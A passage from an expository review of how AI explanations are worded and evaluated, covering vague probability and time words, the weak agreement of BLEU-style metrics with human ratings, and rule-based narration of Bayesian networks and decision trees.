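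The forecasters used "by midday" in much the same way, mostly for 12:00. They disagreed about "by evening", as the number of times each forecaster used it for the three most common hours shows:

| "By evening" referred to | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Forecaster 3 | Forecaster 4 | Forecaster 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 30 | 5 | 2 | 27 | 13 |
| 21:00 | 13 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 11 |
| 00:00 | 2 | 9 | 80 | 5 | 14 |

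The matching was imperfect, finding the expected time in 86% of cases for phrases with an obvious meaning, such as "by midnight". But such errors would have affected "by midday" too, and they cannot easily explain why Forecaster 3 nearly always used "by evening" to mean midnight while Forecasters 1 and 4 usually meant six o'clock. The same oil-rig staff read forecasts by all five forecasters. A crew planning to unload a boat at eight in the evening could not tell from "by evening" whether the wind would change before they started or after they had finished.

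The problem also occurs outside forecasting. In *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, Reiter and Sripada (2002) asked 21 academics and postgraduates at Aberdeen which of five people "knows Java", a programming language. Everyone excluded a person who had only heard of it and included one who could write complex programs. Thirteen included a person who could write simple programs with loops but not complex ones. Two gas turbine experts agreed that six sensor signals were "oscillations", but only one of them used the word for two more. These small groups shared a workplace or a profession, so the wider public would probably disagree at least as much.

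*Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (Reiter, Sripada and colleagues, 2005) describes SumTime-Mousam, a generator that always translated data into words by the same rules and avoided words that few forecasters used or that they used differently. In one comparison, which tested only the wording, regular readers of marine forecasts compared a forecaster's text with a version that had the same content in the program's words. According to Reiter, 51% found the program's version easier to read, 17% preferred the forecaster's and the rest saw no difference.

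That is a strong preference among people who used such forecasts. However, it does not show that they understood the times better, because nobody asked them when they expected the wind to change. The program's wording also differed from the forecasters' in other ways, so consistent time phrases may account for only part of the preference.

### Side effects and climate forecasts

SumTime's developers wrote their rules after studying how people used the words. Official bodies have more often decided what a word should mean and expected readers to accept the definition. A European Union guideline defined five terms for how common a medicine's side effects are, from "very rare" for fewer than 0.01% of people to "very common" for more than 10%. In *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients*, Berry, Knapp and Raynor (2002) report four studies in which more than 750 people estimated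 their chance of a side effect from a verbal or a numerical description. People given the verbal descriptions grossly overestimated the risk. The researchers advised against using the terms until more was known about how patients understand them.

One reason might be that in everyday English "very common" means much more often than one time in ten. The definition is precise, but it doesn't help a patient who has never seen it. A patient who greatly overestimates the risk of a side effect may refuse a medicine that would have helped.

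The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a similar scale for probabilities. "Virtually certain" means more than 99%, and "unlikely" means less than 33%. Under the official definitions, a 13% chance is "unlikely" in a climate report, while a side effect with the same chance is "very common" in a medicine leaflet.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, studied how the public reads the IPCC's words for probability. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. People tended to underestimate the high probabilities and overestimate the low ones. A reader who takes "very likely" and "very unlikely" to be closer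 to even odds than the scientists intended will think the scientists know less than they do.

Printing numbers beside the words raised the share of people who interpreted them as the IPCC does from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news summary of the study. Most people still did not follow the scale. One of the researchers suggested that people's opinions affect how they interpret the words. If so, a clearer scale would solve only part of the problem.

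### The ecologist and the leaves

A reader may also be unfamiliar with the thing a word describes. In 2017 Alonso, Ramos-Soto, Reiter and van Deemter published an exploratory study of natural-language explanations for fuzzy rule-based systems. These systems make decisions using rules that contain vague words, such as "if the leaf is long and its edge is fairly smooth, it is species A" (an invented example). Membership functions determine how well each condition fits a particular leaf. Because "long" is part of how the system reached its decision, an explanation that uses the word can be faithful in a way that "moderate risk" is not when a program adds that phrase to a regression model's output.

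Some of the explanations in this study, which Reiter mentions, still failed. An ecology professor struggled with them because they used unfamiliar features. Better boundaries for "long" would not have helped him if he never considered length. One expert's experience cannot show how common the problem is, but he struggled even though he knew far more about leaves than most users would. Reiter suggests prioritizing messages about features the reader already uses. If the model relies on unfamiliar features, though, this could leave out what mattered most to the prediction. An engineer debugging the model would have less trouble, since she probably knows the features already.

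### Choosing a scale for the reader

The simplest remedy for mismatched boundaries is a fixed scale, in which each word always stands for the same range of numbers. Programs can follow such a scale more consistently than people can, but language models, whose choice of probability words researchers have tested since 2024, do not do so automatically. Consistency is most useful to people who read many texts from the same system, because, as Reiter and Sripada suggest, they may learn how it uses words. Someone like John, who reads a single explanation of his cancer risk, cannot learn this way, so the writer needs words that most people already understand in the same way. Arria, which sells NLG software, also recommends this in *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, which notes that nearly everyone took "by midnight" to mean 00:00.

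A developer can also fit the scale to a group of users. She might ask a sample of them how well "low" and "moderate" describe various risks, and base the membership functions on their answers. The doctors on the ward for very ill patients would then get different boundaries from the public. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues consider how to improve the word scales in those two fields. A fitted scale takes more work, since each new group needs its own survey, and it cannot remove disagreement within the group. If 13 of 21 colleagues think that someone knows Java, no boundary for "knows Java" will suit all 21.

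Ideally, a program would consider both how likely a reader is to misunderstand a word and how much harm this would cause. The logician Rohit Parikh had proposed this approach, but Reiter and Sripada thought it impractical. Developers might be able to estimate how often people misread a word, but they rarely know exactly what each reader will do with the text.

Reiter and Sripada instead recommend some redundancy. If people might disagree about which book is red, a program can write "the thin red book", so that readers unsure about the colour can go by the thickness. A number beside a vague word helps readers in the same way. UK regulators recommend this combination for side effects, as Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2009) describe in *Communicating the Risk of Side Effects to Patients*. Budescu (2016) proposed to the IPCC that each word have a default range, which authors could narrow when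 their data allowed. "Likely" might normally mean 60% to 85%, but a well-supported finding could be "likely (65%–75%)".

For John, this could mean writing "a low risk (6%)". The number takes a little longer to read, and the word may still influence him more than the number does. But if he would not call 6% low, he can see that he disagrees with the program's choice of word, which he could not see from "low" alone.

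## 2019 to 2023: automatic metrics compared with human ratings

It takes a study to find out how readers interpret a single word or whether a whole explanation is good. By 2019, researchers were training neural networks to write explanations, using large collections of explanations written by people. Each test case therefore came with a reference text that automatic metrics could use. *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review, lists BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE as widely used metrics where reference explanations exist.

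Reiter had warned against relying on BLEU, but much of his evidence came from other kinds of text, such as weather forecasts, so automatic metrics might still have worked for explanations. In 2021 and 2022, several groups tested this by comparing the metrics' scores with readers' ratings.

### How the metrics score a text

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, based BLEU on n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. The n-gram precision, pₙ, is the share of the candidate text's n-grams that also occur in the reference text. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula as

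BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty, which lowers the score of a candidate shorter than the reference and otherwise equals 1. Without it, a program could score well by writing only a few words that are likely to appear in the reference.

Suppose that the reference is "John smokes so he is at risk" and a program writes "John smokes so he is not at risk".

| Sequence length | Sequences in the candidate | Also in the reference | Precision |
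|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 7 | 7/8 |
| 2 words | 7 | 5 | 5/7 |
| 3 words | 6 | 3 | 3/6 |
| 4 words | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |

The four precisions multiply to 0.125, and the fourth root of 0.125 is about 0.59. A perfect match scores 1, so this is a high score for a sentence that means the opposite of the reference. "Smoking puts John in danger" is a fair paraphrase of the reference but shares only the word "John" with it. With no shared pairs of words, p₂ is zero and so is the whole score. Some versions of BLEU replace the zeros with small numbers, which gives the paraphrase a score just above zero.

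ROUGE, which came from research on summaries, mainly measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the candidate. All seven words of the reference occur in the negated sentence, so its recall for single words is 1. For pairs of adjacent words, it is 5/6. The variant ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between. Here, that is the entire reference.

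METEOR combines precision and recall for single words, with more weight on recall. It accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, so "smoking" can match "smokes". It also lowers the score when the matching words are scattered, but the extra "not" only splits them into two groups. CIDEr and SPICE come from image captioning. CIDEr gives more weight to unusual phrases, and SPICE compares the objects and relations that two captions mention.

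BERTScore and BLEURT use BERT, a language model that represents each word as a list of numbers reflecting its context. BERTScore pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities, so "danger" can count as a near match for "risk". BLEURT is a version of BERT trained to predict how people would rate a candidate text, given the reference. In part of its training, it learned to predict several signals, including scores from older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, for randomly altered Wikipedia sentences. BLEURT scores can be negative.

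### ExBAN: explanations of three diagrams

*A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) tested the metrics on explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which events affect the probability of others. In the first diagram, a burglary or an earthquake can set off a house alarm. In the second, clouds affect both the rain and a garden sprinkler, and either can wet the grass. In the third, harvests and subsidies affect the price of a product, which affects whether people buy it.

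Eighty-five people described the diagrams in their own words, producing 250 usable explanations that the researchers called ExBAN. In a second survey, with 56 valid responses, other people scored explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness (how relevant the information was) and clarity (how clear the meaning was). Readers sometimes disagreed about whether an explanation was clear, so Clinciu and colleagues dropped those with nearly equal numbers of good and bad ratings, which left 142. They chose explanations with top marks for both qualities as references.

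They then calculated the rank correlation between each metric and the readers' median ratings. This correlation is 1 if the metric ranks the explanations in the same order as the readers did, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Metric | Correlation with informativeness | Correlation with clarity |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (single words) | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| BLEU-2 (up to 2 words) | 0.33 | 0.22 |
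| BLEU-3 (up to 3 words) | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| BLEU-4 (up to 4 words) | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| SacreBLEU (a standardised BLEU) | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Even the best of these correlations, 0.39, is low. Its square is 0.15, so BLEURT's ranking accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in the readers' ranking. Clinciu and colleagues concluded that BERTScore and BLEURT did better than metrics based on shared words, probably because they are less sensitive to paraphrase. However, BLEURT's lead over BLEU-2 for informativeness is small for a collection of this size, and BLEURT scored slightly below BLEU-1 on the alarm diagram (0.25 against 0.27).

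Two explanations of the third diagram show how counting shared words can mislead. One reads "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" Readers gave it 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity. The other begins "Cost is dictated by the harvest" and explains that the cost decides whether people buy. Readers gave it 7 for both. BLEU-1 was higher for the bad explanation (0.28) than for the good one (0.18), and BERTScore was 0.20 for both. Only BLEURT clearly rated the good explanation higher, at 0.51 compared with 0.30.

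Leaving out the contested explanations probably raised the correlations, because most readers agreed on whether each remaining text was good or bad. A developer comparing two decent versions of a program needs a metric that works on texts that fall between good and bad. The study also could not show how the metrics handle machine errors, because people wrote every explanation in ExBAN.

### e-ViL: explanations of answers about pictures

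*e-ViL* (Kayser and colleagues, 2021) ran a much larger test with machine-written explanations. Four models answered questions about pictures and explained their answers. The questions came from three datasets. Those in VQA-X are simple questions about photographs, those in e-SNLI-VE are about whether a sentence is true of a photograph, and those in VCR are about film scenes, often about what the characters want or will do next.

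For each model and dataset, the researchers took 300 cases in which the model had answered correctly. Three crowd workers per case first answered the question themselves, then judged whether the explanation justified the answer. They chose "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no", scored as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The researchers ignored judgements from workers who had got the answer wrong. This removed 34 explanations and left 3,566, which still made the study the largest of its kind at the time.

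| Metric | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| CIDEr | 0.245 | 0.404 | 0.133 | 0.093 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| SPICE | 0.235 | 0.407 | 0.162 | 0.116 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |

The best correlation between an automatic metric and human ratings over all three datasets was only 0.293. On VCR, Kayser and colleagues found no significant correlation for BLEU, ROUGE-L or CIDEr. CIDEr's correlation of 0.093 would have been significant at a more usual threshold than their p < 0.001, but a correlation that weak has little practical value.

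The researchers suggest that VCR was hardest because its explanations are more speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same answer. In their example, a model answers "yes" to "Is the girl happy?", and the explanation could mention the big smile on her face or the goal her team has just scored. Both are good explanations, but a metric gives a low score to whichever one the reference leaves out. VQA-X explanations are more predictable. For the answer "surfing", one could guess without seeing the picture that the reference will mention a wave and a surfboard.

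METEOR had the lowest correlation with informativeness in ExBAN but came a close second in e-ViL. BLEURT came first in ExBAN and third in e-ViL. A developer therefore could not assume that a metric that had worked on someone else's explanations would work on her own. She would need human ratings of her own texts to check, even though metrics are meant to avoid the expense of collecting them.

### Comparing whole systems

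A metric that is unreliable for single texts might still rank systems correctly, because averaging over thousands of texts partly cancels out its errors. Schuff, Yang and colleagues compared systems by their average scores in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021). They cited the ExBAN result and asked whether BLEURT could replace a user study.

Their systems performed natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each system also generated an explanation for its decision. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man playing the accordion while happy people pass by, and the second describes him performing a mime act while angry people glare at him. One system correctly labeled this pair a contradiction and generated the explanation "Happy people are not angry people."

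Crowd workers judged seven systems and the human reference explanations on 100 such pairs. They were asked whether the decision was correct and whether the explanation was correct, was grammatical and included the necessary common sense. Each question received about 500 answers per system.

The systems' BLEU scores ranged from 18.8 to 29.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, and their BLEURT scores ranged from −0.82 to −0.51. But the crowd workers did not rate the highest-scoring system significantly differently from the lowest-scoring one on any of the four questions.

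Schuff and colleagues discarded almost a third of the responses because people had answered too quickly, and the study may have missed real differences. The ratings were still somewhat informative, because workers distinguished one system, which combined several others, from two simpler ones on the correctness of explanations. The metrics also showed wide gaps in those two cases, but a developer could not use them to predict which wide gaps readers would notice, so BLEURT could not replace a user study.

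Other researchers treated metrics as one source of evidence among several. *Unsupervised Explanation Generation via Correct Instantiations* (2022) calls BLEU too harsh for explanations and adds ROUGE, BERTScore and another measure of similarity in meaning. Three people also chose the better of two explanations in 100 cases.

### Grammar, sufficiency and conciseness

The difficulty arises partly because readers value several qualities at once. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), annotators scored explanations separately for grammar, sufficiency (whether the text shows why the answer follows from the question) and conciseness, among other qualities. For answers to common-sense questions, BLEU and BERTScore matched the grammar scores well but clearly diverged from the scores for sufficiency and conciseness. Many explanations with low BLEU scores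 satisfied the annotators, and BERTScore had the same problem to a lesser degree.

Li and colleagues based this comparison on a chart for one dataset and gave no correlations, so it is weaker evidence than the ExBAN and e-ViL studies, but their main results point the same way. Their program rewrites a language model's first attempt at an explanation. On the common-sense questions, rewriting cut the average length from 27 words to 15. On a scale from 1 to 3, it raised the score for conciseness from 1.73 to 2.59 and the score for sufficiency from 2.02 to 2.17. BERTScore rose slightly, but BLEU-4 fell from 3.15 to 2.78 out of 100, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would have rejected the program.

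In an explanation of an AI output, giving enough information matters more than good grammar. In the ExBAN corpus, people rated "The grass is getting wet" 7 for clarity but only 1.5 for informativeness, because it explains nothing.

### What a correlation with ratings can show

If a metric correlates well with human ratings, developers can use it to guess what readers would think of a text, which is useful for small decisions during development. Kayser and colleagues themselves used metrics to choose the settings for their models, because asking people about every combination would have cost too much. They then had people evaluate the finished models, which limited the harm a poor choice of setting could do.

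However, a metric that predicts ratings may still be a poor measure of usefulness, since people can feel helped and decide badly, as in Biran and McKeown's stock experiment. Even if ratings correlate positively with good decisions, the metric may not. Two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their squares add up to more than 1. With a correlation of 0.293 between the metric and ratings, ratings would have to correlate with good decisions at about 0.96 to guarantee that the metric also correlates positively with good decisions.

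Faithfulness is even harder to measure, because automatic metrics compare only two texts and use no information about the model. Two calculators might both give John a 6% risk of lung cancer, one mainly because he smokes and the other mainly because of his age. If the reference text is "John smokes so he is at risk", a program that writes this sentence gets a perfect score for both calculators, although the sentence misdescribes the second. A metric that agreed better with readers' ratings would not solve this, since readers who see only the text cannot tell the two calculators apart either.

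In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2022) retrained the best model from e-ViL. One part of this model answers a question about a picture and passes information to a second part, which generates the explanation. He also trained a version in which the second part received only the question and answer as text, so its explanations could not describe how the first part had processed the picture.

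Removing access to the picture hardly changed the scores. On e-SNLI-VE, METEOR was 19.2 out of 100 for both versions, and BERTScore fell only from 81.6 to 81.2. On VQA-X, the version without access scored slightly higher on both metrics. In one example, the photograph showed someone riding a horse, and the sentence to check had a person ordering an omelette at a diner. With information from the picture, the generated explanation was that nobody can do both at once. Without it, the explanation was that a person cannot be at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time.

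A third version received only the answer, such as "yes" or "surfing", without the question. On e-SNLI-VE its METEOR score fell to 8.8, so the metrics did give lower scores to explanations unrelated to the case. On VQA-X it still scored 18.0, compared with 20.6 for the retrained original. Much of a good score on VQA-X therefore came from learning what explanations of a given answer usually look like.

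### Why reference texts lost their value

Comparing generated texts with a reference makes sense only if the reference is better. If a program writes a better text, that text may score lower because it differs from the reference.

This had already happened on some datasets by 2021. In Schuff and colleagues' study, the human reference explanations ranked in the lower half on all four questions, although the differences from the systems were not significant. The study also cites an earlier experiment in which a large language model's explanations were rated 12% higher for correctness than the references.

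The reference explanations, many of them written by crowd workers, had never been perfect. When Kayser and colleagues asked people whether the explanations in e-SNLI-VE justified the answers, 17% of the judgements were "no" or "weak no". *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* points out that such explanations can be quite subjective and argues for assessing their quality before using them as ground truth. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) note in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* that if people explain the same thing very differently, one cannot expect a model trained on their explanations to be more consistent.

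Human-written references kept their lead for longer on other tasks. In e-ViL, human explanations averaged 79 out of 100 and those of the best model averaged 69. In Li and colleagues' study, people's explanations of common-sense answers also scored higher than every system's on sufficiency. But most of these systems used language models that were small by later standards. The best e-ViL model generated its explanations with a version of GPT-2 that had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The scores and correlations from this period reflect how the metrics performed on text from such systems. They don't show how well the same metrics would rank explanations from the language models of 2026.

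From 2023, researchers increasingly used large language models to grade explanations, which does not require a reference text, and some later designed metrics for narrative quality. Researchers also kept using the older metrics, and *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, describes automatic metrics as still in extensive use.

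## 2020 to 2024: rules for narrating Bayesian networks and decision trees

While some researchers trained neural networks to write explanations, others wrote rules that turned a model's calculations directly into sentences. Reiter co-wrote much of the rule-based work, which addressed his narrative challenge for Bayesian networks and decision trees.

A model that combines many inputs at once is hard to explain as a narrative. The facts in a narrative need an order, and each should lead to the next or contrast with it, but a regression adds up its inputs and gives the same total in any order. Reiter compares the difficulty with recognising a face. He can easily recognise his son, even in a poor view, but finds it very hard to describe him well enough for other people to pick him out.

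### From likelihood ratios to "because" and "even though"

In a Bayesian network, such as the three from the ExBAN study, the arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes' values. When a user enters an observation, like an abnormal X-ray, an algorithm updates the probabilities of the other variables.

The simplest update needs only multiplication. Suppose that 5% of a clinic's patients have a certain lung disease, which is odds of 1 to 19. Smoking is six times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it, so it has a likelihood ratio of 6. Having no family history is 0.8 times as common. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds for a smoker with no family history are

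1/19 × 6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.25

This is a probability of 0.25 / 1.25, or about 20%.

A program can choose its linking words from these ratios. Smoking has a ratio above 1, so it supports the conclusion and the program introduces it with "because". The missing family history has a ratio below 1, so the program uses "even though". It might write, "His risk is raised to about 20% because he smokes, even though the disease does not run in his family." The program can also use the ratios to decide which fact to put first. Their logarithms are 1.8 and −0.2, so smoking matters far more, and a short text could leave out the family history. Like a SHAP value, the ratio alone cannot show that smoking causes the disease.

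This fails when pieces of evidence interact. In *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, Sevilla (2021) gives the example of a wet floor, which suggests rain. Learning that a sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, but only if someone has seen the wet floor. Because the sprinkler evidence has no fixed ratio, a program must consider the other evidence before choosing its linking word.

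*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) uses a network in which C is true only if A and B are both true, and A and B each have a 50% chance. C starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Learning that A is true raises it to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 3, and learning only that B is true does the same. Multiplying the odds by 3 twice would give 3 to 1, or 75%, but C is certain when A and B are both true. A text that presented A and B as separate reasons would therefore understate the case for C.

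### Finding and wording the arguments

Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter (2020), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language*, reviewed earlier attempts to explain these networks in words. Many early programs produced stiff, ready-made text, and later ones mostly filled in templates. In one system for predicting a blood-clotting disorder, Kyrimi and colleagues listed the important evidence and its effects in bullet points. The clinicians who tried it had mixed opinions, and the study did not show that it increased their trust.

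Sevilla wanted to explain the routes by which evidence affects a conclusion. SHAP can show that bronchitis matters for predicting shortness of breath, but bronchitis affects that prediction by two routes. It can cause shortness of breath directly. It also suggests that the patient smokes, which raises the chance of lung cancer, another cause. Sevilla calls a route like this, or a combination of them, a factor argument.

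His main example is ASIA, a small teaching network about lung disease. Smoking can cause lung cancer and bronchitis, and foreign travel can lead to tuberculosis. Either cancer or tuberculosis can cause an abnormal X-ray. Suppose a patient has an abnormal X-ray but no tuberculosis, and the user asks about lung cancer.

The program finds every path from an observation to lung cancer, discarding those that pass through another observed variable. It then follows each path one step at a time, using the probability table to calculate what the evidence so far implies about the next variable. It divides this by what the table implies without the evidence to get the evidence's effect. In the network with A and B, for example, the odds of C rise from 1:3 to 1:1 when A is true, so the effect is 3.

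When paths meet, the program decides whether to present them together by comparing their combined effect with the product of their separate effects. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the program treats the paths as dependent and combines them into one argument. The X-ray and the absence of tuberculosis belong together, because ruling out tuberculosis points to cancer only once something suggests a lung disease. The two routes from bronchitis to shortness of breath hardly interact, so the program can explain them separately.

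Each argument then gets a strength, the logarithm of the odds it would produce if the reader started with no preference between the outcomes. For the X-ray and the absence of tuberculosis, this is

log (0.9515 / 0.0485) = 2.98

The program sorts the arguments by strength, whether they count for or against the conclusion, and usually shows only the strongest few.

Finally, templates turn each step into a sentence. They use "causes" for a step that follows an arrow and "is evidence that" for a step that goes against one, from an effect to its cause. For example, the abnormal X-ray "is evidence that the patient has a lung disease (strong inference)". For a step like the one about tuberculosis, the program can also contrast what one would usually conclude from a lung disease with what one concludes when tuberculosis is absent. Unlike a regression, the network has arrows that give the program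 grounds for causal language, but they represent what the network's builders assumed about causes.

In the 2024 version, the strength of a step determines an adverb, as in "strongly more likely". The last column converts the logarithms into odds:

| Adverb | Change in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Tenuously | under 0.1 | less than 1.1 |
| Weakly | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Moderately | 0.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 2.7 |
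| Strongly | 1 to 10 | 2.7 to 22,000 |
| Certainly | over 10 | more than 22,000 |

For the smoker at the clinic, the program would describe the effect of smoking as strong and the effect of his family history as weak. But "strongly" covers everything from evidence that triples the odds to evidence that multiplies them by 20,000. It also describes how much the evidence changes the odds, not the resulting probability. If 5% of patients have lung cancer, an argument with a strength of 2.98 raises the probability to only about 51%. The program's short version of the same argument reads "we infer that the patient has lung cancer (strong inference)", which a patient would surely take to mean more than an even chance.

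The argument strengths are approximate. Sevilla and colleagues compared the probabilities implied by the arguments with those from a standard algorithm on seven networks with between 5 and 37 variables. The average error was between 7 and 14 percentage points, depending on the network. The rank correlations between the two sets of probabilities were at least 0.92, but the method tended to exaggerate the strength of the arguments. It also became slow on large networks, because the number of paths grows very quickly. Sevilla and colleagues recommend it for networks of around 20 variables.

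### The 2024 evaluation

To find out whether people liked the explanations, Sevilla and colleagues used the ASIA network in three scenarios. One required predictive reasoning, from causes to effects, and one required evidential reasoning, from effects to causes. The third was intercausal, where one possible cause affects the probability of another. They compared three explanations:

- The baseline only stated the change, for example that the probability of not having bronchitis had risen from 55.0% to 80.7%.
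- The incremental explanation, based on the work of Kyrimi and colleagues, listed the important evidence that supported the change and the important evidence that did not.
- The factor-argument explanation went through the steps from the evidence to the conclusion.

All three came with pictures of the network, and the factor-argument version added arrows showing the direction of the reasoning. The researchers recruited 25 people from their professional network, mostly in computing and engineering, and excluded four who misunderstood the task or rushed it. Each participant saw two of the three scenarios and scored every explanation from 1 to 5.

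| | Baseline | Incremental | Factor arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Helped me understand how and why the probability changed | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| Votes for the most helpful explanation | 9 | 5 | 27 |

The lead in understanding over both alternatives was statistically significant. Some participants found the factor arguments too detailed, though others valued the detail. When asked which explanations would work well together, participants most often paired the factor arguments with the baseline, which gives the actual probabilities.

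This is good evidence that technically trained people prefer to see the steps, but weaker evidence that the text caused this preference, since most participants found the pictures very helpful and only one version had the extra arrows. The researchers also combined the results for all three scenarios, so the results don't show whether joining dependent paths helped with intercausal reasoning, where it should matter most. No clinicians took part, although the network was medical, and the researchers did not test whether participants had understood the reasoning as well as they thought.

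### Predictions that contradict expectations

A decision tree should be easier to narrate than a Bayesian network, because it works in steps. It applies a series of tests to the input, and each result determines the next test, until it reaches a prediction. The usual explanation lists the results along that path. It is accurate, but it can puzzle readers if one of the results seems to point to a different outcome.

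Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Decision-Tree Predictions by Addressing Potential Conflicts between Predictions and Plausible Expectations*, wrote rules to deal with such surprises. In one of their examples, a decision tree for childcare admissions gives priority to a child who already has good childcare. In the training data, 54% of children with good childcare went on the waiting list and only 11% got priority. The explanation therefore begins with what one might expect, which is that such a child is "a great deal more likely" to go on the waiting list. It then uses "However" to introduce the tree's path, in which, among children of average health whose parents have challenging jobs, those with good childcare are almost certain to get priority.

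The program detects four kinds of conflict by comparing percentages in the training data with the tree's prediction:

- The predicted outcome seemed unlikely, given one of the child's features.
- A different outcome seemed more likely, as in the example.
- A feature seemed to support the prediction, but the tree did not use it.
- A feature seemed to support a different outcome, and the tree did not use it.

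The program selects a comparative phrase based on the difference between two probabilities, using a scale from a 1989 study of how people use such phrases. It also prints the percentages.

The researchers tested the explanations on the childcare tree and on a second tree that predicted whether customers would leave a telephone company. Of 109 responses, 83 were valid, roughly half for each tree. Participants imagined being the centre's director or a sales representative, saw a case with the relevant percentages, and guessed the outcome. They then saw the tree's prediction with two explanations, one that addressed the conflict and one that gave only the path.

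In the childcare cases, participants preferred the explanation that addressed the conflict 112 times and the path alone 45 times. For the telephone company, the figures were 117 and 78. People's willingness to act on the prediction, from 1 to 5, depended on what they had guessed:

| | Explanation with conflict | Path only |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare, prediction matched the guess | 3.64 | 3.41 |
| Childcare, prediction did not match | 3.40 | 2.87 |
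| Telephone company, prediction matched the guess | 3.14 | 3.17 |
| Telephone company, prediction did not match | 3.25 | 2.83 |

The extra information helped most when the prediction surprised people. When the prediction was not surprising, participants in the childcare study rated the longer explanation as more misleading or irrelevant than the path alone. Explaining only that the tree had ignored a feature gave no clear benefit in either study. Length may account for some of the preference, since the explanations that addressed a conflict averaged 60 words and the others 29. But length alone cannot explain why some of the long explanations did no better.

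Greater willingness to act on a prediction is an improvement only if the prediction is right. The telephone company's tree was wrong for 20% of the test cases, so a reader's surprise may be justified. An explanation that acknowledges her doubt and then answers it with "However, the AI system has learned" could persuade her to drop a correct objection. Maruf and colleagues measured what people said they would do, but not whether the explanations helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

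### Explaining a whole tree

The path for one patient does not show what the tree would predict for anyone else. Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024) point out in *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* that it also doesn't show the patient when the model does not hold. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether people could understand an explanation of a whole tree in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*.

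Their trees predicted whether a patient's risk of heart disease was high or low. In one example, the explanation of a single path says that Mr Bender is at high risk because his weight is unhealthy and he drinks more than a certain amount, even though he is not a heavy smoker and does not have high cholesterol. The explanation of the whole tree lists all four rules that lead to high risk and says that Mr Bender "follows Rule 4". The program put features that seemed to contradict the prediction at the end, after "even if".

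The researchers recruited 50 people online and excluded one for lack of effort. Participants ticked the features they thought the model would use, read the prediction and an explanation, and ticked the features again. They also rated how well they understood the model. Each person saw five explanations, including a list of features with positive SHAP values. The harder versions had larger trees and features that contradicted common assumptions.

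| | SHAP list | One path, easy | One path, hard | Whole tree, easy | Whole tree, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated understanding (0 to 1) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Share of features wrong | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The ratings did not differ significantly, but the errors did. People made the most mistakes with the hard explanation of a whole tree, which also had the highest average rating, so a developer who saw only the ratings would have had no reason to avoid it.

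Part of the difference between whole trees and single paths may come from how the researchers counted errors. For a single path, they counted only the features on the path as correct, but for a whole tree they counted every feature in the tree, including any that had not affected the patient's result. Mr Bender's tree, for example, also uses HDL cholesterol, a separate measurement that is not on his path. If participants left it out because they understood that it had not affected his result, the researchers would still have counted an error. This difference in counting cannot explain why errors nearly doubled between the easy and hard explanations of a single path, because the researchers counted errors in both the same way.

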